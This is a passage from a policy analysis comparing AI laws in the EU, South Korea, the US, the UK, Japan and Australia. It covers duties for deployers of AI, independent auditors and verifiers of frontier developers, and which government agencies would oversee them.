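South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar category, "high-impact" AI. It is separate from the compute-based high-performance category, though Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can belong to both. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* lists nuclear safety, drinking water, transport, health care, and credit evaluation and loan screening among the high-impact fields.

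A business that offers high-impact AI must have a user protection plan, provide for human supervision and document its safety measures. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), it must also "make efforts" to assess the AI's effect on fundamental rights. This requirement is softer than the EU's.

Companies must also tell users in advance that a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI, and clearly label AI output that is hard to distinguish from reality. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes one of several amendments before the National Assembly this summer, under which developers would add a machine-readable mark and the companies that build services on their models would add a visible label. Another bill would exempt simple edits such as colour correction.

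The Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, but with little enforcement so far. The government promised a grace period of at least one year for both fact-finding investigations and fines (Yoo, 2026), so it could end in late January 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000 (Park, 2026). A critic writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that the government had neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. The ministry itself had said that the grace period was intended to have the same effect as a moratorium.

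Companies are also unsure whether the Act covers them. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the Act defines a deployer as someone who provides AI products or services using a developer's AI. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out a problem with the word "provide". A lender that screens applicants with AI it built itself provides loans and uses the AI only internally. It could therefore argue that it is neither a developer nor a deployer, and so need not tell applicants about the AI. Kang did not endorse this reading but wanted the law to rule it out, because people who don't know AI was involved can hardly contest the result.

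김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that Kang also found it unclear whether using AI to set insurance premiums or trade shares automatically is high-impact, and how to treat personnel decisions other than hiring. When an employee makes the final decision after seeing an AI score, someone also has to judge how much the score influenced it. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that fall outside the law's high-impact category but could still hurt consumers.

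Lawmakers have so far put AI adoption first for public bodies. Since 21 July, the Act has called for public institutions to give AI products and services priority consideration, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). In August, a bill was still pending that would require security reviews and limits on system access before those institutions use AI.

### What the US bills leave to others

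The FRONTIER Act places almost no requirements on deployers, leaving their regulation to the states, and the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts also focus mainly on developers. The bill text from Trahan's office does not define "deployer". A bank that uses someone else's model internally does not "deploy" it under the bill, because it does not pass the model on to anyone.

In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House told federal agencies to test their own "high-impact" AI systems before use, assess the effects and give people a way to appeal. Private companies that deploy AI are subject mainly to general laws, such as those on discrimination and consumer protection, and to state regulation.

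Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care and complete annual impact assessments, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops both requirements and keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Deployers must notify people before such a decision and explain a bad outcome within 30 days, and the law provides for human review, according to *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) by the security firm Bright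 Defense.

The new law puts less emphasis on prevention. The 2024 act would have required a lender to look for bias before anyone complained, while the new law relies much more on rejected applicants to question the result. But an applicant sees only one decision, and discrimination usually shows up only across thousands. The new law should be cheaper to follow, and it does apply to banks, since the legislature extended it to financial services and health care, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

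### Services that minors use

Rules to protect minors have much broader support in the US. In March, the White House asked for age checks and safety features, although it wanted little other regulation. The FRONTIER Act preserves state laws protecting minors.

The rival draft from Sen. Blackburn's office contains a duty of care towards minors, safeguards for them, and a study of age verification. It also includes the GUARD Act, which Republican Sen. Hawley and Democratic Sen. Blumenthal first introduced in October 2025. The act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages.

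California's law on companion chatbots has been in force since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break.

These duties apply to whoever runs the service, which may be a start-up that rents its model from a large laboratory. Age checks may also require adults to hand over an identity document to prove they are not children.

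The EU has relied more on bans. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. On 2 December 2026, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images took effect. A deployer violates this ban only by using a system for that purpose, so accidental output is not a violation. In South Korea, a pending bill would add children and teenagers to the vulnerable groups that the AI Basic Act protects.

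### A bank that screens loan applicants

Suppose a bank builds a loan-screening tool on the frontier model made by Cedar, the largest of the three invented developers. The model scores each application, and a loan officer makes the decision. The table shows what each party would have to do if the bank operated in each place.

| | European Union | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank to applicant | Notice that it uses AI; on request, an explanation of the AI's role | Advance notice, if the Act covers the bank | Reasons for a refusal; in Colorado, also advance notice and human review |
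| Bank to authorities | Results of its impact assessment; reports of serious incidents | Records of its safety measures | Ordinary banking supervision |
| Cedar to bank | Technical information and help, with an exception | No clear division of responsibility | Whatever the contract says; in Colorado, also documentation of intended uses |
| When | From 2 December 2027 | Now, but without fines until at least late January 2027 | Federal credit law now; Colorado from January 2027 |

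In the EU, the bank would have more duties than an ordinary deployer. Cedar's model is not high-risk while Cedar sells it for general use. The bank changes the model's intended purpose by using it for credit decisions, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The bank must then manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The loan officer's role doesn't change this, because the Act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk. If the bank had bought a finished scoring product from a specialist firm, that firm would be the provider and the bank only a deployer.

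The Act makes some allowance for existing supervision. A bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law has met its duty to monitor the system and can keep the logs with its other financial records.

In South Korea, the bank could try a version of the argument Kang described, since it provides loans and not AI. The argument is weaker for the bank than for a lender that built its own model, because the bank uses a developer's AI to provide a service. But the Act's wording leaves unclear whether a loan counts as an AI service.

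In the US, the bank's main duties are decades old. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars discrimination in lending and entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bank to name the agency that supplied it. A score of 43 out of 100 is not a specific reason, so the bank needs to know which factors produced the score. Cedar's transparency report under the FRONTIER Act would not help much, because the Act would not require it to mention bias in lending.

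### When only the developer has the information

If approvals for applicants from one district fell from 60% to 50% the week after Cedar updated its model, the bank could confirm the change by running old applications through the tool again, but it could not see the training data or find out what Cedar had altered. If Cedar did not announce the update, the bank might not notice for months.

There is a good case for holding the bank responsible anyway. It chose to use the model for lending, has the records to test it, and can buy from another developer. Cedar may have thousands of customers and cannot test its model for every use. But a small bank has little power to make a frontier developer answer questions, and it will struggle to meet a duty to manage risks if the developer withholds information.

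Under EU law, when a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Since the Omnibus, it can be fined for failing to do so. There is a large exception, however. A developer owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. Cedar could easily add that sentence to its terms of use, and a bank that turned the system into a high-risk one anyway would have all of a provider's duties and no right to Cedar's help under that rule.

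A separate paragraph of the Act requires the bank and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and access the bank needs. That paragraph does not contain the same exception, and it is unclear how the two paragraphs interact. The safest course for a European bank is to get the written agreement before it builds anything.

Colorado leaves more of the question to the courts. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that developers and deployers may be liable for discrimination according to their relative fault, and that the law voids contract terms that shield a party from liability for its own violations. Cedar therefore could not use its contract to make the bank pay for Cedar's own discrimination. This seems fairer than holding one side liable for everything, but a court can divide the fault only if someone can show what each company did.

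Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at South Korea's National Assembly Research Service, raised a similar problem at the November seminar. Jeong wanted companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident, and asked who should be responsible when a model works well on delivery but develops a fault after further training or an update. AI agents make the problem harder because they may take many steps before anyone checks their work. A check at the end may come too late to prevent damage, while having staff approve every step leaves little point in using an agent. Jeong suggested deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval, and studying the costs of any new rule before enacting it.

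## Who checks the developers' work?

A frontier developer knows more about its model than anyone else, but it has the most to lose if a safety assessment goes badly. Legislators can still leave the assessment to the developer, or they can license private bodies to judge its safeguards, have a government institute test the model, or require the developer to hire an auditor.

| Arrangement | What the checker judges | Who chooses the checker | Examples |
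|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assessment | Whether the model is safe enough under the company's rules | The developer | FRONTIER Act, EU AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Hired auditor | Whether the company followed its rules | The developer | FRONTIER Act, Illinois law |
| Licensed private verifier (IVO) | Whether the safeguards are good enough | The developer, from a list of licence holders | FRONTIER Act |
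| Government institute | What the model can do and how dangerous it is | The government | The EU's evaluation power, SAFE AI Act |

The FRONTIER Act combines the first three, though only very large developers need an IVO. The states have done less so far. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), only Illinois's law, of the three state frontier laws, requires third-party audits, and Virginia has only told officials to study whether IVOs would work.

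### The annual audit

Under the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the auditor would report whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with its own safety framework. The auditor would report a skipped test as a deviation, but would not have to say whether the tests in the framework were any good.

The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring or contracting with people who understand frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. It is less clear whether a firm could audit a developer while also selling it $20 million of consulting. US law restricts the other services a financial auditor can sell to its client, and a committee could easily copy that rule.

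The auditor can see unredacted records and talk to staff, but the developer may forbid copying and note-taking and insist that the auditor read everything on its premises. These limits protect real secrets. They also make it hard to write a careful report, because the auditor has to recall thousands of pages from memory.

The bill requires a developer to retain its first auditor by the same date that it must publish its framework, so the auditor may at first have almost nothing to check. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the audit, but the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

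### Licensing and access for IVOs

To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan to the Under Secretary for AI Security. The plan sets out its tests and methods, how it will prescribe fixes and check that developers make them, how it will keep up with new technology, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry, and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses have acceptable safeguards. Nobody could literally satisfy the second condition, because an IVO can recommend changes but cannot make a developer adopt them.

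A very large developer must retain an IVO within one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. A single IVO with room for only one client would start that one-year period for every very large developer. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, so the duty would probably not bind anyone for at least a year and a half, and it would never bind if no applicant qualified.

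An IVO has better access than an auditor. It can ask for unredacted records, staff and systems, and any restrictions must be "narrowly tailored" to protect business secrets. Its report must describe any material limits on its work, so a developer that obstructs it may be exposed. The bill does not specify whether "systems" includes a version of the model without its safeguards, which evaluators need in order to find out what a thief could do with the weights.

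If an IVO finished a report on the invented company Cedar on 1 March, the next steps would be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO sends the report to Cedar and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| By 15 March | Cedar tells the IVO in writing how it will respond to the recommendations |
| By 22 March | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is enough |
| By 31 March | Cedar sends this opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted version of the report |
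| By 1 September | The IVO finishes its next report |

The IVO must send an extra report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also order an assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

### Referrals and lost licences

If an IVO concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so a hesitant IVO could spend weeks confirming a suspicion first.

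Safeguards count as adequate whenever expected benefits outweigh the risk, so a very useful model could pass despite posing an imminent catastrophic risk, and the IVO would then have no duty to refer it. The sponsors probably did not intend this gap, and could fix it by making imminent risk the only condition for a referral.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its methods become obsolete, if it departs from its plan in a way that seriously weakens its work, or if it loses its independence. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the safeguards were inadequate because the developer didn't make that fix.

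This gives IVOs a good reason to look hard for problems, but also to recommend far more fixes than necessary to protect themselves. An IVO's mistake may never be discovered unless it leads to a catastrophe or someone else examines the same model.

An IVO would face little other legal risk. The bill forbids it to knowingly misrepresent anything material in a report, but the fines in that section apply only to developers. After a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

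Some immunity is reasonable, since a small non-profit could not insure itself against a pandemic. But the bill's immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe that happens. If an IVO raised a false alarm and Cedar lost $5 billion in sales, the clause would not stop Cedar from suing. Other legal protections might, but the bill as written protects an IVO better when it misses a disaster than when it wrongly warns of one.

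### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

To apply the benefit test, an IVO would have to quantify both the benefits and the harms. Suppose Cedar's new model has $100 billion in expected benefits, and the only catastrophe to consider is an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. US agencies often value a statistical life at around $13 million when writing rules on matters like road safety, so the deaths would count as $13 trillion in damage. The model would pass if the chance of this pandemic were below about 0.8%.

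Nobody can measure that chance well enough to apply the test. One expert might put it at 0.1% and another at 3%, and no available experiment could show which was right. Evaluators can test whether a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen, and how long a skilled team needs to get around its safeguards. To turn the results into a probability, they would also have to estimate how many people would try, how many of those could get into a laboratory, and how often the authorities would stop them. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident partly because pumps and valves have long failure records, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

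The benefits are also hard to measure. If a rival already sells a model that is nearly as good, Cedar's model adds little, but the bill does not specify whether to count total benefits or only the additional ones. Most of the evidence would probably come from Cedar's own forecasts. The comparison is lopsided because it counts every benefit but only catastrophic risks, which exclude fraud, lost jobs or an accident that kills 40 people.

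The test also allows a developer to take bigger risks if its model is expected to bring bigger benefits. If the expected benefits rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the permissible chance of the pandemic would rise from about 0.8% to about 8%. A developer that passed the test would not have to reduce the remaining risk, even if it could halve it for $1 million. British workplace safety law handles this last problem more sensibly by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

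The sponsors' approach of weighing benefits against risks still has some merit. A ban on models with any catastrophic risk might rule out every frontier model, including ones that would save many lives. Drug regulators make the same kind of judgment, although they have trial results from real patients.

IVOs would probably replace these calculations with simpler checks, such as a maximum score on a test of biological knowledge or a minimum time that safeguards must withstand attack. These would be much more useful than a made-up probability. But each IVO would propose its own checks in its licensing plan, so a developer could pick the IVO whose checks were easiest to pass unless the Under Secretary set strict minimum requirements.

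### When the developer pays its judge

The main objection to the bill's system is that developers choose and pay the bodies that judge them. Perhaps six companies would be in the top tier, so an IVO might get a third of its income from one client. The bill sets no minimum contract length and does not require rotation. Cedar could drop a strict IVO when its contract ended and hire a more lenient one.

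Fathom, the non-profit that developed the IVO model, supports the bill and takes no donations from corporations, including frontier AI labs. The IVOs, however, would depend mostly on fees paid by developers.

The best evidence on this arrangement comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, conducted with the state's regulator. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year. The rules looked reasonably strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for false reports.

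Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the researchers' estimate of what the measurements would cost. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
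- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do this, and their pollution readings were 50% to 70% higher. Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

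Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement in reporting remained when the researchers compared each firm with itself. This suggests that the incentives caused the poor reporting, because honest firms replacing dishonest ones would not explain the improvement.

The result is worrying for the FRONTIER Act because licensing does little to keep auditors honest if the regulator rarely checks their work. Gujarat's old system already had certified auditors who could lose their certificates, as well as a rotation rule, which the bill lacks.

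The experiment does not show that random assignment alone would be enough, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package and could not fully separate their effects. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even if some measurements were repeated.

They also warn that the findings may not apply to other industries. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again to check a result, but two honest IVOs could examine the same frontier model and disagree about its safeguards. This probably makes lenient judgements easier to defend and harder to detect.

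Credit ratings may be a closer comparison, since they are also judgements about future risk. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency that bond issuers pay with one that investors pay. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

IVOs would at least work under much closer public scrutiny than Gujarat's auditors did. Journalists and rival laboratories would read the published reports, and an IVO that approved an obviously dangerous model could lose its reputation as well as its licence. But redactions would weaken this pressure, and readers could not easily spot a report that was only slightly too generous.

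### Letting the government assign evaluators

Trahan's November revision responds to this objection by creating ways for the government to assign evaluators to developers. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan's office at first published only a section-by-section summary and said the bill text would follow.

Assigning assessors to developers would help less if developers still negotiated the fee, because a developer could pay well for a quick, shallow assessment. Paying assessors a flat fee from a central fund would avoid this. The July bill already makes large developers pay fees to cover the cost of registration, so Congress could add a charge for assessments.

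How the government would choose an IVO also matters, because an administration could assign the harshest one to a company it disliked and the most lenient one to a company it favoured. Drawing at random from qualified IVOs would prevent this, but it would make little difference if only two had the right expertise.

Regular repeat checks would cost little to add. The July bill lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but it does not require such assessments or say that a different IVO must do them. If six companies each had two reports a year, repeating a random 20% of the 12 reports, as in Gujarat, would add two or three assessments a year.

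The case for letting developers choose their evaluators is mostly practical. Developers would be giving outsiders access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so they want evaluators they trust to keep those secrets. Competition might also encourage IVOs to develop better tests. These are decent reasons to let a developer object to a particular evaluator, such as one with ties to a rival, but they don't justify giving the developer a free choice.

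### Government testing in the EU, Australia and the US

In the EU, the regulator decides when to evaluate a model and who does it. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested don't show whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026.

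This power lets the AI Office investigate models but does not require it to test every one. Routine outside checks come from the code of practice, whose signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, or if it searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic, but a company that dislikes outside testing may not search very hard.

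Australia's government plans to require developers to allow independent evaluation, but it has not announced who would choose the evaluator, who would pay, or whether the evaluation must happen before release. Unless the bill settles these points, a company could comply by giving a university team a few days with the public version of its model, which would reveal much less than an IVO could find.

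In the US, government testing remains voluntary. The SAFE AI Act, which would place evaluators inside the companies, and Senator Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give government testing a legal basis. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Obernolte to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Senator Cantwell's principles for AI legislation include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

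A government institute has no client to please and can use classified knowledge about weapons that no private firm could get, so it is the best choice for testing whether a model could help someone build nuclear or biological weapons. But it can face political pressure, as CAISI did this year when officials told it to pause its public reports. A private IVO with a duty to publish could be a useful check on both the government and the developer.

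### The supply of evaluators

All of these systems need people who can find dangerous abilities in a frontier model, and there are not many of them. Most work for the developers, which can pay much more than a non-profit or a government. The rest work at a few organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The Super Intelligence Force's 31 December deadline for developers to hire external safety auditors has made the shortage more urgent, because several companies now need such people at once.

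The US government is short of them too. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, describes CAISI as under-resourced and points to the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. It also says that a new office in the Commerce Department would probably not do better.

Strict independence rules would reduce the supply of evaluators further. Many of the best evaluators used to work at a frontier laboratory, and some may still own shares in it. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether evaluators that accept such help can hold a licence. Banning former employees would probably exclude too many good people. Requiring them to sell their shares and barring them from evaluating their old employer's models for a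 few years would remove most of the conflict of interest.

The July bill makes some provision for a shortage of IVOs. An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment, for example to a biosecurity laboratory, as long as the IVO remains responsible for the whole. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

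But the bill does not say what should happen if there are too few IVOs. If two IVOs served all six companies and one lost its licence, the other could hardly take over its clients at once. The Under Secretary might therefore hesitate to revoke a licence even for serious failures. Financial auditing has had a similar problem since 2002, when the collapse of Arthur Andersen left only four big firms to audit most large companies.

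## Which agency is in charge, and what must it do?

Every duty in a frontier AI law also creates work for the government. Officials must read incident reports, decide whether safety frameworks meet the minimum requirements, and notice when a company hasn't published one. Governments have given this work to several kinds of body.

| Design | Example | Can it compel a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
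| New regulator | Australia's planned AI safety regulator | Yes, under the plan |
| Office or ministry that already exists | The EU's AI Office, inside the European Commission; South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | Yes |
| Several sector regulators | The UK's financial, medical, data and media regulators | Only within their own fields |
| Technical institute | CAISI in the US; the UK's AI Security Institute | No |

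Australia plans a new body to oversee its mandatory safeguards, including reports of security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A new regulator can hire people specifically for this job, but it starts with no staff or experience. Australia's regulator may also come under pressure from a government that wants AI investment. OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, so an early case could concern a company that ministers want to please. The 2027 bill will have to settle whether a minister can give the regulator instructions.

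The EU avoided some of the delay by putting its AI Office in the Commission's digital department, which already had lawyers and investigators. The Office supervises general-purpose models for all 27 member states, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. But the Office's staff work under a politician, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, and the same department funds AI computing centres and promotes European AI companies.

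South Korea's science ministry has a similar conflict. It receives developers' safety results and can investigate companies, but it also leads the effort to make the country an AI power. Bae Kyung-hoon, whom President Lee Jae-myung appointed as minister in 2025, previously ran LG AI Research, which develops some of the country's leading models. With that background, he will understand the technology, but outsiders may doubt that he would be strict with his old employer.

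The UK mostly relies on existing regulators, as the White House asked Congress to do in March. This works quite well when the harm depends on where AI is used, because a medical regulator knows much more about diagnostic errors than a general AI office would. But it works badly for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, since no sector regulator is responsible for the model before someone uses it.

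CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have staff who test models for such dangers, but they cannot make a company hand over a model or delay its release. A developer may be more open with a body that cannot fine it, and engineers can discuss a flaw without lawyers present. But an institute that publishes an embarrassing result may not get early access to the next model.

### The UK committee's call for a single regulator

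The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a different system on 14 September 2026. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that British law applies mainly when someone deploys AI, which places more responsibility on users than on designers. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block it if the risks are unacceptable, and the AI Security Institute has no statutory power.

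The committee wants an AI bill that would establish one independent oversight body. It would:

- act as the central contact for people with concerns about AI
- monitor harms and risks
- set codes of practice and transparency requirements
- punish companies that break the rules

The committee would also ban some uses of AI and require prior approval for other systems with a high risk of harming human rights.

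A single body would clearly help someone who has lost a benefit payment because of an algorithm and doesn't know where to complain. Whether it should also supervise frontier models is less obvious. Thousands of complaints about automated decisions could easily crowd out work on a rare but catastrophic risk, and the two jobs need different experts. Parliament could keep the AI Security Institute separate and give it a legal right to test models, and the new regulator could act on its findings.

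British governments normally respond to such reports within two months, which would have been mid-November. Ministers do not have to accept the recommendations, and carrying out this one would require the AI bill they have not yet introduced.

### Japan's duties for its own government

Japan's AI Promotion Act mainly sets duties for the government. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister, and requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. The cabinet approved the first plan in December 2025.

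The act also directs the government to support research, provide access to computing facilities and data, train people, and write guidelines that fit international norms. If AI harms people's rights, officials must study the case and can then give companies guidance and advice. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the act sets no penalty for those that don't.

A cabinet-level body can settle disputes between ministries more easily than a small office in one of them. But the cabinet has many other concerns and no technical staff of its own to examine a model. The arrangement also depends on companies following the government's advice. A large Japanese company that values its relations with ministries may do so, but a foreign developer with few staff in Japan has less reason to follow advice it dislikes.

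### What the FRONTIER Act asks of the US government

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives most of the government's work to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The table lists the main duties in the bill text.

| Official | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Commerce | Appoint the Under Secretary | None |
| Under Secretary | Issue rules on safety frameworks, IVO licensing and significant changes to models or frameworks | 180 days after enactment |
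| Under Secretary | Open confidential channels for incident reports and for large developers' reports on catastrophic risk | 180 days after enactment |
| Under Secretary | Review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks | At least once a year |
| Under Secretary | Review the coverage thresholds and publish the reasons for the decision | At least every two years |
| Under Secretary | Keep a public register of large developers | None |
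| Under Secretary | Decide whether a redaction in an IVO report is justified | 30 days after another official asks |
| Under Secretary | Report to Congress and the president on critical safety incidents | 1 January 2028, then every year |
| Secretary of Commerce | Send Congress each emergency order, and a report on the use of these orders | Within 3 days; twice a year for the report |
| Government Accountability Office | Report to Congress on the market for IVOs | One year after enactment, then every year |

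All three sets of rules would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law, which is very little time. A 60-day public comment period and a single 90-day review by the White House budget office would take 150 days, leaving 30 to appoint the Under Secretary, hire staff, write three proposals and answer the comments. The 16 federal rules that the Government Accountability Office studied in 2009 took about four years on average.

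The bill sets no penalty if the Under Secretary issues a rule late. A developer or advocacy group could ask a court to order the Under Secretary to finish, but that would take time too. Developers must publish safety frameworks even if the rules aren't finished, but IVO assessments can't start without them. Late rules would therefore delay the bill's only outside judgement of whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

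The register also has a gap, because it lists only large developers. It would omit Birch, the invented laboratory with almost no revenue. Birch would have to report a critical safety incident, but the Under Secretary might not know the company had a frontier model until that report arrived. Requiring every frontier developer to file a one-page notice would fix this at almost no cost.

The bill also authorises no money for the new office. Fees from large developers cover only registration costs, so the rules, licences and incident reviews would need other funding. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the post in one line of the definitions and gives it no special hiring powers.

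### What happened to CAISI's role

The June discussion draft had given the same work to CAISI, an existing body. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department gave it its current initials in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Its full name changed again this year, but the initials stayed the same. Because CAISI has no statute of its own, a Secretary of Commerce can redirect or close it without asking Congress. The UK's institute is in a similar position, and ministers changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025.

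The June draft would have written CAISI into law under a director chosen by the Secretary of Commerce. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* describes CAISI's technical work as writing voluntary guidelines and standards on matters such as tampering with models, attacks through suppliers, and interpretability (methods for understanding how a model reaches its output). CAISI would also have studied national security risks and monitored foreign competitors. DLA Piper explains that the director would also have licensed IVOs and received developers' incident reports. CAISI would therefore have been a regulator as well as a technical body.

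The draft authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that the draft would not have created a new federal agency, though giving CAISI these powers came close to creating the new rulemaking body the White House had opposed.

The July bill does not mention CAISI. The sponsors may have wanted to separate the two jobs, which would be reasonable, because developers might share less with a laboratory that can use its findings against them. But the Under Secretary would then need technical advice, and the bill does not specify who would provide it.

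Congress could keep CAISI as the laboratory through a separate bill, H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved in June. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's measurement and standards agency (House Science Committee, 2026). According to Roll Call, it would also authorise funding. If both bills passed, the department would have one AI body that can test models and another that can regulate companies. That could work well, but only if the tester has to share its results with the regulator, which a single sentence in either bill could require.

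### The November revision and a Senate-confirmed head

Trahan's revision of 19 November addresses part of this criticism. It would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, whose head would need Senate confirmation. In the July text, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, although the department's other under secretaries require it.

A confirmation hearing would let senators ask nominees about their shares in AI companies, their technical knowledge and their willingness to stand up to a large developer. It would also give the Democrats, who take control of the Senate in January, some influence over a regulator in the Trump administration. Confirmation would also remove one possible ground for challenging the July bill's rules. The US Constitution requires Senate confirmation for the most senior officials, and a developer could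 argue that the Under Secretary is one of them, though that argument might well fail because the Secretary supervises the post.

Senate confirmation can take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013 because many Republicans objected to the bureau's design. A temporary appointment filled part of the gap, and the law let the Treasury Secretary exercise some of the bureau's powers in the meantime. A frontier AI law should likewise let an existing official exercise some of the agency's powers until its director is confirmed, or a dispute over one nominee could hold up every rule.

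Senate confirmation also does not protect an official already in office from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. The president could therefore remove the head of the Office of AI Security for being too strict, although it might be difficult to find a replacement the Senate would accept.

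### Federal supervision under the SAFE AI Act

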